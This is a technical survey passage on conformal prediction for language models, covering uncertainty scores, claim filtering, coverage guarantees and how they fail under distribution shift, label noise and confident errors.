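Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, start from how often the system should answer. They sort the calibration questions by uncertainty and set the threshold so that the system answers at least a chosen share, $1-\alpha$, of new questions. This step needs no marked answers. They then use Bayes' rule to bound the chance that a given answer is right:

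$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

Here $c$ is the number of right answers among the $n$ calibration answers, and $1-\beta$ is a lower bound on the share of right answers that pass the threshold. Suppose 599 of 999 calibration answers are right and the team wants to answer half of all questions, so the threshold keeps 500 calibration answers. If 420 of these are right, $1-\beta$ is 420/600, or 0.70, and the bound is 0.838, close to the observed share of right answers among those kept, which is 420/500, or 0.84.

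The formula treats $c/n$ as the model's true accuracy, but $c/n$ is only an estimate from the calibration questions. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, the estimate is 65% or higher about 18% of the time. The bound has no margin for this error, so it is not the finite-sample guarantee that Xu and colleagues claim. The guarantee on how often the system answers is not affected by this error.

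### A score from changes in the hidden states

The bound works with any uncertainty score, including perplexity. Xu and colleagues' own score assumes that a model is more likely to be right when its stored knowledge shapes the answer. In each transformer layer, a feed-forward block updates each token's hidden state after the attention step. Earlier research suggests that these blocks hold much of what a model has memorised. The method measures three things:

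- How much the feed-forward update contributes to the new hidden state.
- How far the hidden state rotates. Making the vector longer leaves the order of the next-token candidates unchanged, but rotating it can change which one comes first.
- How closely the hidden state points in the average direction for right answers, and in the average direction for wrong ones.

The method also tracks how each update affects later tokens through attention. For a model with 32 layers, this gives 252 numbers per token. The method summarises them as two distances, one to the typical pattern for right answers and one to the pattern for wrong answers. A small trained model combines these distances with the token's original confidence to produce a corrected confidence, and the final score is the perplexity of the corrected confidences. The score therefore weights all tokens equally, but each token's confidence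 takes the hidden states into account.

Xu and colleagues tested the score on six datasets. The table gives AUROC averaged over the datasets.

| Score | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.655 | 0.720 | 0.663 |
| SAR | 0.667 | 0.737 | 0.697 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.632 | 0.680 | 0.642 |
| p(True) | 0.575 | 0.480 | 0.550 |
| Geometry-based score | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.765 |

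The geometry-based score also gave the highest share of right answers at participation rates from 10% to 90%. Under conformal abstention, that share averaged 75%, so about a quarter of the answers given were still wrong. The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions. For Gemma, AUROC on that benchmark rose from 0.60 with perplexity to 0.86 with the geometry-based score.

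The score had an advantage over most of the others because it was trained on labeled answers. The method used half of each dataset's questions to find the typical patterns and another 30% to train the small model. Training the other scores in a similar way often made them worse, but each was a single number, which leaves little to learn from. A comparison with LARS, which is also trained on labeled answers, would have been more informative.

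### Removing doubtful claims

A long answer can contain a mistake and still be mostly right. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, therefore remove doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole answer. Unlike the sentence selection that Quach and colleagues added to CLM, their method starts from a single response:

1. A language model splits the response into separate claims.
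2. A scoring method gives each claim a confidence.
3. The system removes every claim below a calibrated threshold.
4. A language model joins the remaining claims into a new text.

To set the threshold, the method finds the lowest safe threshold for each calibration response, meaning the lowest one that removes all its wrong claims. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives a compact formula for it:

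$$s_i = \inf\{\tau : \text{every claim with confidence} \ge \tau \text{ is right}\}$$

Suppose we sample five other responses and measure confidence in a claim by how many of them contain it. A response about Canberra makes four claims: it is Australia's capital (5), it lies inland (4), it was founded in 1927 (2) and Walter Burley Griffin designed it (1). The founding date is wrong, so the lowest safe threshold is 3, which also removes the correct claim about Griffin. Split conformal prediction then sets the calibrated threshold from the lowest safe thresholds of the calibration responses.

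If the examples are exchangeable, a new response contains no wrong claims after filtering with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The filtered text corresponds to a prediction set, which consists of all statements that imply the text. Removing a claim makes the text less specific and enlarges this set, so the set is more likely to include the truth.

### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write, split and rejoin the responses, and marked the claims themselves. These are approximate results for the five-sample score, with ties broken by the confidence that GPT-4 stated for each claim:

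| Task | Responses without errors, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25–30% | 80% | 50% |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | 25% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 75% | 90% | 10% |

For biographies, the filter removed about half of the claims from most responses, rather than all the claims from some and none from others. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his birth date and award nominations but kept his newspaper work, books and teaching.

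Each task had only 50 examples. When the researchers used half for calibration and half for testing, the share of responses without errors varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A team using so few examples could easily get 70% error-free responses when it had aimed for 80%.

Requiring every claim to be right is especially demanding for long responses, because errors can accumulate over claims as they do over tokens. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried allowing a fixed share of wrong claims, but found only small gains.

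Later methods try to keep more text. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) trains the claim score to keep as many claims as possible after calibration. It also lets the guaranteed probability vary with the prompt, so the answer to a difficult question can keep more claims with a weaker guarantee. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calibrates each group of prompts separately so that the guarantee holds within each group, but small groups need more cautious thresholds and lose more claims.

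Researchers have also applied claim filtering to systems that search for documents before answering. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) stresses that the filter's usefulness depends on the claim score. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a stricter target may leave the response empty.

An empty response contains no wrong claims, so it counts as a success. If half of all responses are empty and 10% of all responses contain an error, then 20% of the non-empty responses contain an error. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) therefore reports results for non-empty answers separately. In its experiments, stricter targets led to fewer non-empty answers, but the documents fully supported a larger share of them.

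### How the score affects abstention

These methods can use any score fixed before calibration, whether or not it weights the tokens. The error limit still holds with a bad score, but the system abstains more often. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and may give wrong answers on at most 10% of all questions. With a random score, 40% of the answers it gives are wrong, so it can answer only 25% of the questions. With a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one, it can give all its right answers before reaching the limit, so it answers 70% of the questions, and about 14% of those answers are wrong.

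When each question has one candidate answer, abstention depends only on the order of the scores. Platt scaling changes no decisions because the threshold moves with the scores. Isotonic regression can increase abstentions because it gives some answers the same score, and the threshold cannot separate them.

No published test appears to use MARS, CSL or TokenSAR alone as a conformal score. The closest evidence concerns SAR, which combines TokenSAR's weights with a comparison of sampled answers. In Xu and colleagues' tests, SAR had a higher AUROC than perplexity in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and was 0.021 higher on average. Most of this gain came from Natural Questions, where it averaged 0.087, compared with 0.007 on the other five datasets. Because SAR also compares samples, these gains may not come from the token weights.

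The earlier study of feasibility-aware sets included TokenSAR in a combined score, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights either. A direct test would be to calibrate TokenSAR, MARS and equal weights on the same answers and compare how often each abstains at the same error limit.

### Token probabilities or repeated sampling

Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*. The review appeared in *Philosophical Transactions A* in August 2026, according to Omnicuris (2026), a medical education site. They found that methods without logits had smaller prediction sets and lower coverage error, especially on open-ended questions. They had expected methods that use logits or token probabilities to do better than those that use only sampled text.

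Coverage error here is the average absolute difference between measured and target coverage. It is a weak indicator of a score's quality, because conformal prediction gives valid coverage with any score. Coverage also varies less by chance when the calibration set is larger, so a group of studies could have a lower coverage error because they used more calibration data.

Set size is more relevant, but the comparison combines results from different experiments. Ashby and colleagues compared only methods tested on the same tasks and datasets at a fixed target coverage, but they acknowledge that these experiments can still differ in their language models, sampling temperatures, calibration set sizes and evaluation procedures. For open-ended questions, set size also depends on how many answers a method samples and whether it discards questions when none of those answers is acceptable. The review's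 finding is therefore weak evidence that sampling itself makes sets smaller.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and their results are mixed. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found a clear advantage for sampling on long answers but not on short ones. On multiple-choice questions, Ye and colleagues got slightly smaller prediction sets for Qwen-72B with logits than with 50 samples. According to the blog post *Survey of Conformal Predictions for LLMs*, *API Is Enough* (Su et al., 2024) reports better results for sampling than for logit-based methods.

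Su and colleagues' score combines how often an answer appears with the entropy of the sampled answers and the answer's similarity to the most common one. The last two help separate answers that appear equally often. Azizi also has to deal with ties. One version of Azizi's score adds up the shares of all meanings more common than the right one, so every question whose most common answer is right scores 0. If 85% of calibration questions score 0 and the coverage target is 80%, the threshold is 0 and coverage is about 85%. A second version reduces these ties by adding a random fraction of the right meaning's own share.

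## What the coverage guarantee assumes and how it fails

Conformal prediction reaches its coverage target with any score, but only if the calibration data meet certain conditions. The target is an average over questions. Suppose four fifths of the questions are easy and one fifth are hard. Coverage of 98% on the easy ones and 58% on the hard ones gives 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.90, which meets a 90% target. A user who asks only hard questions gets a set without the right answer 42% of the time.

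### Average coverage

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could hold for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25. Patients would prefer a guarantee that applies to people like them, and ideally to each person.

No useful method can give exact coverage on every input without further assumptions. Vovk proved this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, using ideas from Lei and Wasserman. A four-option question may be so rare that it almost never appears in a calibration set. The calibration data then look the same whether the right answer is A, B, C or D. A method that guarantees 90% coverage on this question, whichever answer is right, must therefore include each option with a probability of at least 0.9. Its sets then average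 at least 3.6 options, no fewer than if it ignored the question and included each option at random with a probability of 0.9.

The theorem applies to inputs that have zero probability of recurring exactly. Text prompts are discrete, so each has positive probability, but most long prompts never recur in practice. If one exact question comes up often, a team can calibrate on past occurrences of that question alone.

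A weaker aim is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fifth of the questions. Raising the overall target to 98% achieves this, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.02/0.20, or 10%. But the prediction sets become much larger, and Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical predictions, no method can do essentially better if it must guarantee this coverage for every possible group of that size.

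Guaranteeing coverage for a few groups chosen in advance is more practical. Each group, such as a medical specialty, gets its own threshold, calculated from only that group's calibration questions. This takes more labelled data. With a 90% target, coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.04 for a group with 50 calibration questions, compared with 0.01 for one with 999. If a question belongs to several groups, Barber and colleagues' method uses the highest of those groups' thresholds.

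Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, use regression to fit a threshold $g(x)$ that depends on features of the prompt. For a 90% target, the fit minimises the pinball loss, which for a calibration score $s$ is

$$\ell(s, g) = \begin{cases} 0.9\,(s-g) & \text{if } s \ge g \\ 0.1\,(g-s) & \text{if } s < g \end{cases}$$

Raising a constant threshold slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 units for each score above it and adds 0.1 units for each score below it. These changes balance when one score in ten lies above the threshold. If $g$ can take a different value in each group, the same balance holds within every group. The method also includes the new example's unknown score in the fit, for the same reason that split conformal prediction uses $n+1$.

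Cherian and colleagues tested the method on biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages. A biography counted as an error if more than three false claims remained after filtering. With a single threshold, the error rate depended on how often people viewed the person's page. The conditional method kept the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity by removing more claims from biographies of obscure people and fewer from those of famous people. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists both separate groups and restricted sets of features as partial ways around the impossibility result.

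### New topics and weighted calibration

Average coverage can also fall when the mix of questions changes. If the hard questions in the first example grow from a fifth to half of the total, coverage drops from 90% to 78% with the same model and threshold. The calibration questions and the new ones are then no longer exchangeable.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* by calibrating on one MMLU subject and testing on another. They tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with a coverage target of 90%. For every model, coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and for several models it was below 90% on more than half of the pairs.

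Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the mix. Each calibration question gets a weight $r_i$, which is how common that kind of question is among new questions divided by how common it is in the calibration set. The threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} r_i}{\sum_j r_j + r_x} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $r_x$ is the weight of the new question. The nearest-neighbour thresholds for text generation use a similar sum, but with weights based on similarity.

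Suppose 80 of 100 calibration questions are easy and 20 are hard, while new questions are half easy and half hard. Each easy calibration question has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each hard one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Assume for simplicity that hard questions always have higher nonconformity scores than easy ones.

| Calibration | Threshold for a 90% target | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Coverage, new mix |
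|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 11th smallest hard score | 100% | 11/21 = 52% | 76% |
| Weighted | 17th smallest hard score | 100% | 17/21 = 81% | 90% |

Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. A common measure of its effective size is $(\sum r_i)^2 / \sum r_i^2$, which is 64 here, so the 100 questions are about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones.

The correction is exact only if the weights are exact and questions of a given kind have the same distribution of right answers as before. In practice, a team has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell new prompts from calibration prompts. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, the weight is $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that a prompt is new. A prompt with $p = 0.99$ therefore has a weight of 99. Unless the calibration weights add up to at least 9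 × 99 = 891, no threshold reaches 90% coverage for that prompt, and the system must return every option.

Lin and colleagues avoid this by replacing the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt. They also convert prompts into vectors of 384 numbers before training the classifier. Median coverage rose for all 16 models, and it improved most where ordinary calibration had failed most badly. The prediction sets grew modestly, and coverage still missed the target for some subject pairs. The method needs a batch of prompts from the new subject but no answers to them. Without answers, a team can't check whether the correction worked, and the guarantee includes a penalty term that no one can calculate from prompts alone.

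Coverage can also be unstable even when its average is near the target. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) compared ordinary calibration with a method designed for unknown changes in the mix of subgroups. On a hallucination-detection task, both methods had average coverage near the target, but coverage had a larger standard deviation with ordinary calibration.

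### The same questions with different scores

Coverage can fall even when the questions stay the same, because changing the model or its settings changes the scores. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the option probabilities from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A rule that keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15 then returns one option instead of two, and excludes the right answer if that was the second option.

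*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models at four temperatures and three levels of quantization (the numerical precision at which a model's weights are stored). In the main test, the models ran with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. The table gives the models' average coverage at a 90% target.

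| Questions | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over the other 11 settings | Worst of the other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

These figures are close to a worst case for temperature, because 0.5 was the lowest value tested and nine of the other 11 settings used a higher temperature. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the 4-bit weights and averaged over all four temperatures in use, mean coverage on MMLU-Pro with mismatched calibration was 0.842. The drop also varied by model. In the same comparison on DBpedia-14, coverage under the worst mismatch was 0.220 for one model and 0.890 for another.

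If the team knows the new settings, it can recalibrate. For multiple-choice questions, this only means running the model again, since the right answers haven't changed. For free-form questions, the team must also mark the new answers. If the settings may vary without the team's knowledge, the team can calibrate under each possible setting and use the highest threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, but made the sets larger. A full model update can change the scores in the same way, and calibration maps transferred badly between models in the mathematics tests.

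Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone. They then added messages from other models to the prompt, all giving the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. The right option dropped out of the prediction set on about 20% of questions and entered it on about 3%. When the messages disagreed with one another or were all correct, coverage rose to about 94%.

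Coverage fell much more on doubtful questions than it did on average. For a system that averaged the four models' probabilities, coverage under the misleading messages was 76% overall, but it fell from 87% to 47% on the tenth of questions whose right options had been just likely enough to enter the set. Sets built with the APS score avoided this drop only because they contained nearly all four options from the start.

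Weighting by question type cannot fix this, because the questions are identical and every weight would be 1. The calibration prompts would have to include other models' messages, with the same proportion of misleading ones as in actual use.

### What the labels count as right

As the chest X-ray reports showed, a set can count as a success because the admission function accepted a false text. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) makes this dependence on the admission function explicit by defining coverage in terms of a correctness indicator $A(x,y)$.

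Suppose a judge accepts every right text but also accepts 5% of wrong ones. If a set contains $m$ texts and all are wrong, the judge recognises the failure only if it rejects every one of them. With independent mistakes, the chance of this is $0.95^m$. Coverage of 90% according to the judge then means

$$\text{true coverage} = 1 - \frac{0.10}{0.95^m}$$

| Texts in each all-wrong set | Chance that the judge accepts at least one | True coverage |
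|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 89.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 87.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 83.3% |
| 20 | 64% | 72.1% |

A small weakness in the judge therefore matters much more when sets are large. With ten texts, a team would need to set a target of about 94% to get true coverage of 90%. If the ten texts repeat one wrong answer, the judge will probably treat them alike, and the result will be closer to the first row.

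Random labelling errors in the calibration data usually raise coverage instead. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on labels from one person, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 people on roughly 5% of the images. Coverage of the majority label rose from 90% to about 93%, and the sets grew. Wrong labels tend to have high nonconformity scores, which raise the threshold. With 5% of the labels wrong, sets that contained none of the wrong labels would have to contain 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, of the right ones to reach the 90% target.

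Label errors can also push true coverage below the target. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that this happens with uniformly random errors and a 90% target when the average set contains more than 90% of the options. A random wrong label is then more than 90% likely to be in the set, so the sets can miss more than 10% of the right labels and still reach 90% coverage on the noisy data.

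The direction of label errors also affects coverage. In a simulation with ten classes, Einbinder and colleagues changed 5% of the labels. Random changes raised coverage to about 94%, but changing labels from the rarest classes to the most common ones lowered it below 90%. They also prove that any kind of label noise reduces coverage for some choice of score. Coverage still holds for the true labels if their scores tend to be no higher than those of the recorded labels, an ordering condition of the kind discussed in *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026). A judge that accepts a model's confident mistakes can violate this condition, because it adds low scores to the calibration set where the right answers would have had high ones.

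When a system can abstain, random errors in its calibration labels can make it stop answering. *SCOPE* (2026) uses conformal calibration to decide when to accept a language model's choice between two responses. The study reversed up to 20% of the human preference labels in the calibration set and tested against clean labels. The error rate stayed below the 10% limit, but the system accepted fewer choices. With 20% of labels reversed, it often accepted almost none, because even a perfect model would appear wrong on 20% of the calibration examples, twice the limit.

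If the rate of random label errors is known, *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) can recover the threshold that clean labels would give. This requires a good model of the errors, which is harder to obtain when one language model marks another's work. In the medical tests by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether reference answers supported their claims, and a language model generated some of the references. The resulting guarantee covers agreement with these references, as judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo. People would have to check a sample of the claims to estimate how often they are true.

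### Reusing the calibration data

The proof of coverage assumes that the new question's score comes from the same distribution as the calibration scores. This assumption fails if the team has already used the calibration questions to design the score. Suppose a trained scorer gives a nonconformity score of at most 0.20 to 90% of right answers on its training questions, but to only 75% of right answers on new questions. Calibrating for 90% coverage on the training questions sets the threshold at about 0.20, so coverage on new questions is about 75%.

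Choosing among existing scores can cause a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a team calibrates 20 equally good scores on 99 questions and keeps the one that gives the smallest sets. This favours thresholds that are too low by chance, because they produce smaller sets. With 99 questions, coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the 20 thresholds varied independently, the lowest coverage among them would typically be about 84%. Thresholds calibrated on the same questions tend to vary together, so the real loss of coverage would probably be smaller.

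Recalibrating after seeing the test results also makes the reported coverage misleading. A team might find 86% coverage on 100 test questions, then keep redrawing the calibration and test questions until coverage reaches 90%. Chance alone can produce a difference this large in such a small test, so the final figure reflects a lucky split and is weak evidence of coverage on new questions.

The remedy is to use separate data for designing the score, setting the threshold and measuring the result. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) sets its conformal threshold on examples not used to fit its probabilities. Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 medical questions to train the claim score and choose the guarantee levels, then repeatedly split the remaining questions into 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing. Learn Then Test lets a team compare several settings on the same calibration data, but only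 because it corrects for the number of comparisons or fixes their order in advance.

### Confident errors

Even with correct labels and exchangeable questions, conformal prediction can't identify a falsehood that the model states with high probability. Suppose the model gives a common misconception a probability of 0.97 and the right option 0.01. On all other questions, the right option has a probability of at least 0.20. The effect at a 90% target depends on how common the misconceptions are:

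| Share of questions with such a misconception | Options kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | At least about 0.20 | The misconception is the only option in its set |
| 12% | At least 0.01 | Sets grow on other questions too |

If the model makes confident errors on 8% of questions, they fit within the allowed 10%, so the system can meet its target while always missing the right answer on those questions. If the rate is 12%, the threshold must let in very unlikely options for every question. Abstention has the same weakness. When confident errors exceed the limit, the system must withhold every answer with the same or lower confidence, including many right ones.

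Token weighting doesn't help either, for the same reason that it couldn't correct a confident "Sydney".

Hu and Su looked at questions on which misleading messages had changed a model's top choice from right to wrong. On average across the four models, 12% of these questions had a set containing only the wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, the figure was 71%. A system that acts on every one-option set would have acted on the wrong answer in each of those sets.

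Some confident errors occur even though the model can give the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) showed such errors in experiments and found that existing methods for reducing hallucinations did little to prevent them. *HACK* (2025) looks for them by finding questions that a model consistently answers correctly when asked directly, then testing whether prompts with the same meaning lead to a wrong answer. Asking a question in several ways might expose some of these errors, because the answers would disagree.

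Rephrasing the question is less likely to help when the model has learned a falsehood, since every version may get the same wrong answer. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues that errors from false knowledge usually come with low uncertainty, unlike errors from missing knowledge or random sampling. It recommends combining uncertainty scores with document retrieval, which can supply outside evidence, and with knowledge editing, which changes the model's stored knowledge.
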